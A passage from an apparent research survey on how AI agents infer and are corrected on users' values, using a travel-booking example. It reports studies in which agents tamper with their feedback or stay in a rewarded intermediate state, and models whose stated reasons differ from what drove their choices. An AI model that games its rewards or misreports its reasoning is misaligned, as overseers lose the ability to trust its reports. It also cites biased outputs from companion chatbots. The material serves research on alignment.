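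*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends that a memory display distinguish what the user said from what the system inferred, and temporary states from recurring preferences. A travel agent's profile might then contain "you said: no night trains before meetings" and "inferred from three bookings: prefers cheap hotels". The user would know to check the second entry first. This design recommendation needs testing with users.

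Even an accurate profile doesn't show which of its entries affected a particular decision. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested models with 152 profiles from questionnaires that real people had filled in. For each request for advice, their system calculated a score for every value:

score = importance to this user × relevance to this request

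Relevance could be 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then gave the language model the two values with the highest scores, along with any relevant values that the user considered unimportant. The resulting advice fitted the profiles better than advice from a model given all 19 values. Automated measures produced this result, so it isn't evidence that the people themselves would have preferred the advice. But it suggests that a model can make poor use of an accurate profile. An agent that selects values this way could show its selection next to each proposal, which would help the user more than a separate settings page.

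### When an explanation persuades the wrong person

The man had rated national security 5 out of 6 on the questionnaire, and the only evidence against that rating was that the topic never came up in his casual chats. Yet when he read the model's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues consider this an example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgement. If an agent asked him to confirm its profile at that moment, he might approve the error, and the agent would then have his approval as evidence for it.

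People also change their minds for good reasons. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people reviewed an AI's inferred profiles of how they communicate. One participant agreed with the AI that they had underestimated how much they talked. Another accepted that they dominated conversations but explained that directing conversations was part of their job. A third looked at examples of their compliments and settled on a rating of 2 to 3, below the AI's 4. These participants could compare the ratings with things they had said, and they didn't simply defer to the AI. However, the profiles described habits, which are easier to observe than values.

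One woman in the study by Yun and colleagues is harder to classify. She rated care for nature 5 out of 6, and the model rated it 2. After thinking about this, she said she cared a lot but wasn't doing much about it, and she considered the discrepancy fair. She may have learned something about herself, or the model may have wrongly scored her inaction as a lack of concern and led her to accept the mistake.

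Neither study shows how often people accept a wrong profile because the explanation is fluent. Measuring this would require an independent measure of their values and a comparison group that saw the ratings without reasons. By the end of *AI and My Values*, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues stress that this result reflects participants' impressions, and it can't confirm that the profiles were accurate.

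Yun and colleagues recommend adding friction to explanations by showing how uncertain the model is, which passages it relied on, and why it didn't choose another rating. The man's change of mind about national security is visible only because he had answered the questionnaire before he saw the model's version. An agent could likewise ask "How much does a good night's sleep matter on this trip?" before it shows its guess.

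### Predicting what the person would choose

When the agent predicts what the user would choose, the user doesn't have to talk about values at all. For example, the agent might say it expects the user to take a 70-euro hotel by the station over a quiet one for 110 euros, and the user only has to say whether that is right. By varying the prices and the noise, the agent can show how it would handle trade-offs that haven't come up yet.

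Yun and colleagues did something similar with opinions, having a language model answer five questions as if it were the participant. One question was about wealth, another was about community versus individual freedom, and participants had written the other three themselves. The model gave four answers to each question: one based on the person's chats, one on their questionnaire scores, one on random values and one on views it took to be the opposite of theirs. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 6 for how much it was like them, without knowing what it was based on.

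On the participants' own questions, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, those based on their questionnaire scores 4.62, and the opposite answers 2.27. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.70, partly because they were agreeable and vague enough to suit many people. Using the person's chats therefore raised the rating by about 1.1 points over random values, and this difference is a better measure of what the model had learned than the 4.83 alone.

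These ratings also mix content with style. Participants judged whether an answer sounded like them, so an answer could score well for copying their tone while getting their position wrong. One participant gave a 6 to both the answer based on his chats and its supposed opposite, because he agreed with different parts of each. Predicting a choice between two hotels avoids the problem of tone.

A correct prediction can still come from the wrong values. An agent will predict that the user takes the day train whether it has inferred that the user loves mountain views or that the user fears sharing a compartment. To find out which it inferred, the user has to see its prediction for a case where the two would lead to different choices, such as when the night train has a private, lockable compartment.

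### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A reason or a profile helps the user only if the agent acts on what it displays, and language models often don't. In the ValueActionLens test mentioned earlier, from Shen, Clark and Mitra's *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), the gap between six models' stated values and their actions varied in size with the value, the culture and the topic. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared questionnaire answers with choices in scenarios, and found only a weak match for both humans and language models.

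Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, examined the reasons models give for individual choices. They had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was better on all four. The models also named the attribute that mattered most.

To find out what had driven the choices, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to many of them:

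log-odds of choosing A = w₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Each d is the difference between options A and B on one attribute, and each w measures how strongly that attribute affects the model's choices. Multiplying the two gives the attribute's contribution to a decision. The researchers treated the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the main cause of that choice, and compared it with the attribute the model had named.

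The formula predicted 80.4% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, so the models weren't choosing arbitrarily. But the attribute a model named matched the one driving its choice only 61.0% of the time. Naming one of the four attributes at random would match 25% of the time, so the stated reasons were informative. When Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, models almost never named it.

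Some of the mismatches were close calls. The named attribute differed from the driver 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were most similar, and 11% of the time where one attribute clearly dominated. Extended reasoning brought the stated reason closer to the driver for three of the four model families, in all three kinds of decision, but moved it further away for the fourth.

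The formula is only a reconstruction, and it got about a fifth of the choices wrong, so Freedman and Toni tested it by removing attributes. In 314 cases where the model named an attribute other than the driver, removing the driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the named attribute changed it 36.0% of the time. In these cases, the model's past choices were a better guide to what it would do than its own explanation.

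Asking an agent again is a weak check, because it can give the same wrong account of itself every time. Freedman and Toni also had each model score the importance of all four attributes in a fresh session. These scores were more consistent between runs than the reasons the models had given directly, but they matched the driver no better, at 61.3%.

The decisions were artificial, and the models were fairly small and weighed attributes against a general objective rather than a particular user's wishes. The 61% therefore doesn't estimate how often a travel agent explains itself correctly. The removal test transfers to such an agent more easily. If the agent says it chose the night train for comfort, the user or developer can have it choose again from listings that give both trains the same comfort rating. If it still picks the night train, comfort probably wasn't decisive. One test isn't conclusive,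 because even removing the driver left the choice unchanged in about 40% of the disputed cases. Repeating the test with different prices and arrival times would give stronger evidence.

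## Telling a wrong value from a lack of common sense

Removing attributes one at a time can show that the agent chose the night train because of its price, but not why price decided the choice. The agent may have the wrong idea of what the user cares about, or it may not have realized that a train arriving at four in the morning leaves its passenger at a closed station with nowhere to go. If the agent missed the problem with the arrival time and the user tells it that money matters less, it will spend more on every later trip without learning that stations can be closed at night.

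### Three questions about a bad action

Three questions, asked in order, separate the likeliest causes.

1. Did the agent foresee the outcome? In other words, did its prediction of what would happen include the thing the user dislikes? If not, it had a false belief about the world or overlooked something.
2. Did it predict that the user would object? If it did and went ahead anyway, it either gave the objection too little weight or misunderstood the instruction and thought the user had already accepted the drawback. (It may also have had no choice, for example because of a spending limit.)
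3. If it predicted no objection, did it have any way to represent one? If its estimate has no feature or word for what the user minds, the cause is a missing value. If it has one, the weight is probably too low.

Here is how the answers might look for the night train.

| What the agent predicted | Likely cause | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The train arrives at eight (it really arrives at four) | False belief about the world | Give it the right timetable and let it choose again |
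| It arrives at four, which the user will dislike, but saving 60 euros makes up for it | Wrong weight | Raise the night fare until the agent switches trains |
| It arrives at four, which the user will dislike, but the user ordered "the cheapest" | Misunderstood instruction | Take the word "cheapest" out of the request |
| It arrives at four and the user won't mind, and the estimate has no entry for safety at night | Missing value | Offer two trips that differ only in safety |

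Several causes can be present at once, and none of the studies below tests these questions together. The answers shouldn't be based on the agent's own account of its reasons, since Freedman and Toni found that such accounts are often wrong. It is safer to give the same listings to a fresh session and ask it to describe the user's night hour by hour, then predict how the user will react.

### What counts as common sense

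Common sense is knowledge of how the world works and of what people ordinarily want, which instructions leave unsaid. An agent lacks common sense in a particular case if it doesn't have the relevant knowledge or doesn't use it.

Suppose someone tells a robot to go to a door. The robot knows that its path will knock over a vase and that the vase will break, but nobody has told it that this matters. Its knowledge of how the world works is perfect, but it lacks common sense because it doesn't know that people ordinarily want their vases whole. Its value estimate is also wrong, because it either gives broken vases zero weight or has no feature for them. So a lack of common sense and a wrong value can be the same error. This error is a matter of common sense because nearly any owner would object, so the correction belongs in the robot's defaults, where it will protect other people's vases too.

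If the owner makes mosaics and wants the vase in pieces, a robot that carefully steers around it has common sense but is wrong about this owner. The same is true of an agent that avoids the four o'clock arrival for a baker whose shift starts at five. What people ordinarily want also depends on where they are. An agent that leaves no tip in New York because it learned tipping customs in Tokyo has common sense for Tokyo but not for New York.

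The hardest case is an agent that can explain all of this when asked, but didn't consider it when it booked the train. By the definition above, it lacked common sense on that occasion, although it had the knowledge.

### What an unbroken vase can tell a robot

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, used the vase to show how a robot might learn preferences that nobody thought to state. Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. But she has been walking around the room herself, and the vase is still unbroken. If she didn't care about it, she might well have broken it by now, so its condition is evidence that she does.

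Behind this lies the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI: a specification has to cover what should stay the same as well as what should change, and the list of things that should stay the same is endless. Shah and colleagues tried to infer part of the list. In their method, a weighted sum of features scores each state of the room. For every candidate set of weights, the algorithm works out how likely a person with those weights would be to leave the room as the robot finds it:

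p(room | weights) = sum of p(past | weights) over every past that ends in this room

The method picks the weights that make the state of the room most likely, taking into account a prior guess about the weights, and combines them with the weights from the instruction. In the test room, the robot learned a penalty for broken vases and walked around the vase.

A simpler robot could just avoid changing anything. This also saves the vase, but it fails when people want a change. In another test a toy train needed fresh batteries to keep running, and Alice had already used one of her two. When the instruction mentioned only the door, robots that penalized side effects let the train stop. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred that Alice wanted it to run and put in the other battery. (It couldn't really tell whether she liked running trains or disliked batteries.)

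The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it on the way to the door. The robot did better when it wasn't sure where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase. A travel agent that reads a user's old receipts faces the same difficulty. If the receipts show no night trains in five years, the user may dislike night trains, or none may have run on the user's routes.

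These were tiny grid worlds whose workings the robot knew completely, and the researchers had supplied "number of broken vases" as a feature. The method can therefore correct a weight of zero, but it can't add a missing value. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of these restrictions with a system that learned its own features and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot. Neither version would pick up a preference that people haven't acted on. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which everybody wants but did nothing to put there.

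### Common-sense failures in 2026

An agent built on a language model has been trained on a lot of text about vases, so it seldom lacks knowledge about them, but it can fail to use what it knows. Early in 2026, someone on Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

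*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on this question and two similar ones, with six phrasings of each. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, got 16 of 18 prompts right. The other six models together got 9 of 108.

The study also varied the distance and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine. A model that understood the problem would recommend driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, all seven models became gradually more likely to recommend driving as the distance grew, along nearly the same curve as for the coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted the curve by a roughly constant amount. The models traded this need off against distance, as though having the car at the car wash were optional. A user could easily mistake this for a wrong weight.

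Broader tests give somewhat higher scores. Models averaged 40% on the questions about unstated physical requirements in *BrainBench* (2026), which attributes the errors to a failure to activate knowledge that the models have. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li et al., 2026) combined several kinds of tempting shortcut with several kinds of hidden requirement, and no model scored above 75% under strict marking. Even these scores may overstate the models' ability. When Li and colleagues removed the hidden requirement, so that the obvious answer became the right one, 12 of 14 models did worse, by up to 39 percentage points. Some of the earlier correct answers probably came from a bias towards the less obvious option. GPT-OSS-120B, which did so well on the car wash question, is among the models that the paper describes as neglecting requirements when they apply.

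The prompt surrounding a question can also affect the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a structured reasoning prompt produced the right answer every time when the whole prompt was 10 lines long, but 0–30% of the time inside a 60-line prompt from a working product. Agents that book trips usually run on long instructions, so a short test in a chat window may make them look more sensible than they are in actual use. The car wash question is also now famous, so a newer model that says "drive" may have learned the answer to that one question. A fresh question would be a better test.

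Asking an agent directly whether it foresaw an outcome gives the answer away. A model that never considered the car will say yes to "Did you realize the car has to be there?" The prompt "Tell me what I do when I get there" checks for the same understanding without mentioning the car.

### When the person sees a different situation

People lack knowledge too, and an agent that overlooks this will misread their values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine someone who is standing in a bike lane without knowing it. An observer who assumes the person knows might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

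The study used mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks in the way. Some blocks had light blue notches that a person could walk through, but someone who hadn't noticed the notches would treat the whole block as a wall. One simulated walker preferred pink but didn't notice the notches, so in two of the three mazes it couldn't find a way to the pink goal and went to the yellow one instead.

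A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that the walker saw the maze as it was, concluded with confidence that the walker preferred yellow. Rane and colleagues' alternative inferred the walker's preference and the walker's picture of the maze together:

P(preference, picture | path) ∝ P(path | preference, picture) × P(preference, picture)

It correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink. When 100 people then saw the same paths, 70% got this walker's preference right. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% did.

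Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint algorithm's and at 0.757 with the standard one's. This is weak evidence about how people reason, because four cases are very few for a correlation and the instructions had warned participants that walkers might overlook the notches. But the experiment does clearly show how a wrong assumption about what someone noticed leads to a wrong conclusion about what they want.

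The user who paid more for the day train may be in the same position as the walker, if a cheaper day train left an hour later and the user never saw it. Before lowering its estimate of how much this user values thrift, the agent could show them the cheaper train.

### Means that look like ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a different Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, health is a terminal goal, which she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, which she wants only because it leads to health.

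Marklund and colleagues use a small example to show that confusing the two can be disastrous, even though an agent that values the means might be expected to at least make progress towards the end. The agent is normally in an ordinary state, worth 0 to the person. Occasionally it can enter an intermediate state, worth −1 per step, from which it can reach a goal with a large reward. It then returns to the ordinary state.

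Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance to leave the ordinary state comes up in 1% of steps. A full round takes about 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the agent estimates the intermediate state's value at 5, because people are pleased when they see progress. By that estimate, staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, while completing rounds earns about 1.03. The agent therefore stays there forever, and the person gets the worst possible result, a loss of 1 per step.

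Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly confusing means with ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and chances to pursue it are rare enough. Lowering the score of the means therefore may not fix the problem, though it would if the score were just a weight set too high.

The confusion arises easily when agents learn from people's comparisons. People tend to judge a course of events partly by where it seems to be heading, but the usual learning method assumes that they judge only what has happened so far. In a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. It learned a reward for climbing and then stayed on the top rung. But the theorem covers only the small example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for most real cases.

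If the user chose the day train to be rested for a meeting, the train was a means to that end. An agent that records "likes day trains" won't suggest taking a train the evening before and staying in a hotel. Suggesting this would also help the agent find out whether the user likes day trains or only wanted to be rested, because a user who only wanted to be rested may well accept.

### Goals stated for a different agent

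People also word their requests according to what they believe the helper can do. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a user who asks a household robot for tea. The user assumes it will use the good leaves on the high shelf and suggests climbing a ladder to get them. But the robot can't climb ladders. Its quickest option is to use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, which would satisfy the request as stated but disappoint the user.

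Asking the user "Is that all you want?" wouldn't help, because they can't imagine the robot doing the task any other way. Similarly, nobody thinks to add that the tea should contain water.

The user's plan is useless as instructions, but the robot can learn about the goal from it. The robot simulates the plan in a world where it can climb, as the user believes it can. The simulation ends with a cup of good tea and a ladder next to the cupboard, and whatever the user wants must be among those facts. The robot can then ask about them one at a time, for example whether the user minds if it doesn't use the ladder.

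To decide which facts to ask about, the robot estimates how well each would explain the effort in the user's plan:

p(fact is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |length of the user's plan − length of the shortest plan that achieves the request and the fact|)

β stands for how reliably people plan sensibly, and the user's mistaken picture of the robot determines both lengths. Fetching a ladder is a strange detour if the user just wants tea. It makes sense if the user wants the good leaves.

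Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on 25 standard planning problems after deleting part of the goal in each. In 13 of them the robot needed no questions, because it could bring about everything the user expected, but one problem needed an average of 29. In the small block-stacking problems the robot asked only slightly fewer questions, averaging 7.3 instead of 8 in the largest. The users were simulated and never answered wrongly, and the robot knew exactly what they believed about it. The results therefore show that the calculation works, but not whether real people would put up with the questions.

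A traveller who asks for "the cheapest train" may likewise be picturing a human travel agent, who would never suggest one that arrives at four in the morning. In that case the traveller expected the wrong thing of the AI agent, and neither the traveller's thrift nor the AI agent's estimate of it needs to change.

### Amber's odd profile

In Liscio and colleagues' online consultation on COVID-19 rules, the ranking of values inferred for Amber differs from society's. Suppose hers puts freedom far above safety, society's does the reverse, and her agent asks why she voted for a particular proposal.

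She might reply that she voted to allow visits to care homes because her father lives in one. If the system's list of values doesn't include family, it will have counted her vote under the closest value on the list, which was freedom. The list is missing a value and needs to be revised.

If family is on the list, the system may have misread her. Perhaps she argued for opening schools because she thought children were safer there, and the language model classified any argument for opening things as an argument for freedom. Liscio and colleagues mention that such a model may need adjusting for a minority language. She may also have said too little on the platform for a good estimate, in which case the agent only needs to ask her more.

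Or Amber may accept her own ranking but dispute society's. Then it makes sense to check how the system combined everyone's rankings, and perhaps to use an egalitarian rule. If she accepts both rankings, there is nothing to fix.

It makes sense to check the list of values first, because a missing value distorts every later step. If the system has been counting family as freedom for Amber, it has probably done so for others, and society's ranking will be wrong too. Liscio and colleagues want the people concerned to help make any change to the list, rather than leave it to the software. This is sensible because only Amber can say what her vote was about.

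### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a system would need Amber's explanations even if it had a complete record of her behaviour. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the actions. Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

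The user who turned down the night train may want a good night's sleep and choose sensibly. They may also want a terrible night's sleep and always pick the option that least serves their wishes, or want nothing and book day trains out of habit. The last two explanations are absurd, but they predict the same bookings as the first on every future trip, so observing more bookings can't rule them out.

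The usual way to get rid of absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation, so simplicity can't tell a person's wishes from their exact opposite. Pure habit is among the simplest explanations of all. A realistic account, in which someone has certain wishes and a particular set of human weaknesses, needs a lot of extra detail. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it.)

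People manage to interpret each other every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply these "normative assumptions". Designers therefore have to build some into any system that infers values from behaviour.

Errors milder than the absurd ones can also lead an algorithm to infer the wrong values, as Steinhardt and Evans show in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the algorithm assumes they knew it was closed, it will infer that they wanted a walk. In a simulation, someone has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, an algorithm that treats people as rational apart from random slips is very confident that this person doesn't care about the paper, while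 a version that allows for procrastination never becomes confident of that.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct estimate of someone's values either. If someone does 99 days of boring work to achieve something on the hundredth, a system that models them as enjoying boring work will predict their behavior correctly 99% of the time.

Further evidence can narrow down the explanations for what a person did. It helps to know what the person knew when they acted, to follow them long enough to see what their efforts lead to, and to ask for their reasons. Their reaction to new information is especially useful. If the walker says "Oh no, it's closed", that shows they wanted to go to the café and didn't know it was closed.

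Talking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. A person's explanation of their actions is evidence of their values only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say and know roughly why they act. That assumption sometimes fails, but it is much weaker than assuming that everything people do serves their values.

### Asking the user to diagnose the failure

The user can also help find out what went wrong inside the agent, but watching it fail is not enough. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. Someone at home asks for a glass one, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The user will probably blame the table. In a pilot study with a simulated robot arm, none of the five participants identified the real causes of its failures better than chance.

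Peng and colleagues' method gives the user a comparison to look at:

1. The user watches the failure and demonstrates what the robot should have done.
2. The system edits the scene by changing colours, shapes or the presence of objects, until the robot's existing program does what the user demonstrated. It looks for the smallest edit that works, such as turning the glass mug into a ceramic one.
3. The user sees the failed and successful attempts along with the edit, and says whether that difference should matter for the task.
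4. If it shouldn't, the system makes many copies of the demonstration with different materials and retrains the robot on them.

The edit shows what changed the robot's behavior, and the user can then say whether it should matter. If the user wants all mugs fetched the same way, the robot understood the goal but couldn't carry it out with glass. If the user considers the glass object a cup and never wanted it, material is part of the goal. *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (Peng, 2023) makes the same distinction between failing to infer what the user wants and failing to take the right actions.

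Twenty people tried the method on 12 simulated tasks each. They identified the cause of the failure significantly more often after seeing the edited version than after seeing the failure alone, and the gain was largest in the setting with the most shapes and colours. The paper describes the two conditions as successive steps, so part of the gain may come from having a second try. When the difference mattered to the goal, participants said so 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the robot would have learned to ignore something relevant. The researchers also assigned the goals, and people may be better or worse at judging what matters to goals of their own.

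The system's biggest limitation is that it can only edit things on a list someone has given it. If the real cause isn't on the list, the search may find nothing, or may find a different edit that happens to work.

The same approach might suit an agent that books travel, though Peng and colleagues tested only simulated tasks of moving around and handling objects. The developer would edit the listings until the agent chose the day train that the user booked. If the agent switches once the developer adds that the station is closed when the night train arrives, it probably lacked the common sense to work that out for itself. If it ignores the closed station and switches only after a large cut in the day fare, it probably gives price too much weight. If the user says that neither the closed station nor the fare was the reason for their choice, the developer could next look for a value missing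 from the agent's estimate.

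## Ways of giving a correction

A user who realizes that the agent underrates sleep still has to communicate this to it. They could delete the night train, pick another train from a list, give the itinerary two stars, or write "I can't sleep on trains". All of these are corrective feedback, which means any human response meant to change an agent's behavior or its estimate of what the person values.

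The table compares nine ways of giving a correction. The last column uses the causes from the night-train diagnosis: a false belief about the world, a wrong weight, a misunderstood instruction or a missing value.

| Form | What it tells the agent | What it leaves ambiguous | Cost to the person | Cause of error it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | Something about the current action is unacceptable | Which part, and what to do instead | Little effort, but the person has to be watching | Any cause when harm is close, though it identifies none |
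| Accepting or rejecting | Whether this proposal is good enough | Why, and how close a rejected proposal came | One click per proposal | Wrong weight, after many answers |
| Choosing between options | One option is better than the others on offer | Which difference decided it, and whether any option is good | Reading all the options | Wrong weight, if the options differ in few ways |
| Scoring | How good the result is overall | What earned the score, and what a 3 means to this person | A moment's thought | Wrong weight |
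| Demonstrating | One good way to do the task | Which details matter and which are habit | As much work as doing the task | Misunderstood instruction, if the goal is hard to describe |
| Pushing a robot's arm | How this movement should change | Whether the push was about height, speed or distance | Some effort, and being within reach | Wrong weight on something visible in the movement |
| Editing the output | What to change, and an acceptable replacement | Whether the edit reflects a fact, a taste or this occasion | Anything from one word to a rewrite | Wrong weight or misunderstood instruction |
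| Stating a reason | Which consideration mattered | How much it counts against others, and whether it is the real reason | Finding the words | Missing value or false belief |
| Stating a rule | What to do in every case the rule covers | The exceptions | Thinking ahead | Misunderstood instruction, or a firm limit |

These entries follow from what each form contains, and the studies below test only some of them. Forms that take less effort usually leave more explanations for the user's choice open, but a short reason can be an exception. "I can't sleep on trains" takes a few seconds to type and rules out most other explanations. The rule "never book night trains" is just as quick to type, but it would also exclude a train with a private sleeping compartment that the user might have liked.

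### Correcting before or after the action

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 survey of software developers, 57% said they watched their coding agents and stepped in when needed. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Many would rather correct an agent earlier. They wanted it to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and to pause when instructions were ambiguous (57%).

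A correction that comes after the action has another weakness, which *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a personal assistant. The assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to do whatever raises the satisfaction they report. Over time, it may learn to make the user easier to satisfy instead of serving their current wishes.

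One remedy is for the agent to describe each action and get the person's approval before taking it, but that would take up a lot of the person's time. Uesato and colleagues instead had their agent take one action and ask about another, which it picked independently. Suppose an action tampers with the rating system so that every score comes out ten points too high. An agent that asks about the action it just took will credit the tampering with those ten points. If it asks about an independently chosen action, the extra points go to whichever action it asked about, so tampering has no advantage on average.

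In a simulated 3D environment, standard learning agents tampered with their feedback, but the modified ones didn't. The mathematical guarantee covers only tampering that shifts all scores equally, and it assumes that the person understands the consequences of what they approve.

### A choice with its reason

The day train is better than the night train for sleep, safety and views, so if a user chooses it, the choice is evidence for all three values. If the user adds "I can't sleep sitting up", the agent can attribute the choice mostly to sleep.

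Siebert and colleagues' survey of choices and motivations relied on this idea. A later paper in the same line of research, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), describes the setup. Each participant divides a fixed number of points among several policy options and explains in words why they gave points to an option. The method records which values each explanation mentions. It relies on the assumption that people will mention the values that influenced their choice.

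Suppose a traveller gives the day train 80 points out of 100. The points alone don't show whether the traveller cares more about sleep or safety, so the method uses their explanation to decide. But if the traveller is afraid to share a compartment and embarrassed to admit it, they may say they wanted to see the mountains, and the method would then credit the wrong value.

In Siebert and colleagues' survey, respondents' choices added little to what their explanations already showed, so an agent that can collect only one should probably ask for the explanation.

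*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives clearer figures on how much the content of a correction matters. The researchers planted errors in answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and asked two language models to improve the answers. The feedback was simulated and came in three levels of detail.

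| What the model learned from the feedback | Errors fixed by the smaller model | Errors fixed by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no feedback) | 49% | 86% |
| That something was wrong | 60% | 90% |
| What was wrong | 66% | 93% |
| How to fix it | 81% | 96% |

Even a bare "that's wrong" helped, but details helped more, especially for the smaller model. The errors had correct answers that a capable model could often find by itself. A model can't work out that a particular user is afraid of shared compartments without being told, so detail may matter more for corrections about values, though this experiment didn't test that.

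### Learning from edits

People who use an agent to write something often edit the result because they need it to be right. This makes edits a convenient source of feedback, since the user is doing the work anyway. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed a method called CIPHER that turns edits into written descriptions of what the user likes:

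1. The agent drafts a text and the user edits it.
2. If the edits are substantial, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain them, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. The agent stores the description together with a numerical summary of the document it was working on.
4. For the next task, it finds the most similar earlier documents, merges their descriptions into one and follows it when drafting.

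CIPHER doesn't change the language model itself, and the user can read and correct its descriptions of their preferences. The researchers tested it on summaries and emails across 200 rounds, with GPT-4 playing the user. They measured editing by how many small pieces of text the user inserted, deleted or replaced. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The user still had to edit four to five times as much as with an agent that knew the preferences from the start.

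The simulated user wanted different kinds of summaries for different documents, such as playful stories for news articles and bullet points for Wikipedia pages. When an agent inferred one general preference from the user's early edits and applied it to every summary, the user had to edit more than with an agent that learned nothing.

If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER also takes that as confirmation and stores the description it has just used as correct. This is reasonable for a simulated user who always fixes what they dislike, but a person in a hurry may send a mediocre email as it is.

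The study involved people only in small checks. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73.3% of the pairs a majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best competing method's. Three other people edited summaries according to preferences the researchers assigned. All the preferences were about style, so the study is good evidence that an agent can learn someone's taste in writing from edits, but weak evidence that it can learn their values.

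A successor, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), trains the model itself and considers three ways to learn from an edit. The agent can imitate the edited text, learn that the user prefers the edited text to the original, or treat the amount of editing as a penalty. Imitation works badly if the user fixed only the worst sentence and left the rest mediocre. The preference is still valid, because the edited text is better than the original even if it isn't good.

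Misra and colleagues trained several versions of the agent, each learning from edits in a different way, and then gradually favoured the version whose output the current user edited least. Across a range of settings, this worked better than using any single way of learning. However, they used tasks adapted from those of Gao and colleagues, again with simulated users, so how well the approach works with real people's edits is still unknown.

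### How users correct AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied what users do when a companion says something discriminatory. They collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms and interviewed 20 people who had posted such complaints and tried to correct a companion. The interviewees had used companions for more than six months, at least five hours a week. During the interviews, they tried to correct a biased companion while explaining what they were doing.

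Users noticed six kinds of bias: misogyny, bias against LGBTQ+ people, appearance bias, ableism, racism and bias against poorer people. Misogyny came up in 48 posts and anti-LGBTQ+ bias in 30. One companion told a user it didn't have to listen to her because she was "just a woman". Another threw a disabled user's crutches out of the window during an argument in their role-play.

Participants explained this behaviour in three ways, and most of them used more than one. Seventeen saw the companion as a machine whose bias came from its training data, its design or its developers. All 20 saw it as a baby that other users could corrupt and that needed good teaching. Eleven saw it as a cosplayer playing a character, and attributed its prejudices to that character. One of them didn't much mind prejudice from a "playboy" character because it suited the role. Such a user would not welcome a correction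 that made every character polite.

Fan and colleagues found seven correction strategies and sorted them into three groups. They link technical strategies to seeing the agent as a machine, argumentative strategies to seeing it as a baby, and character strategies to seeing it as a cosplayer, but participants didn't always follow this pattern.

| Group | Strategy | What participants said about the results |
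|---|---|---|
| Technical | Undoing part of the chat, regenerating a reply or rewriting it (11 people) | The effect is often temporary, and undoing also deletes shared memories |
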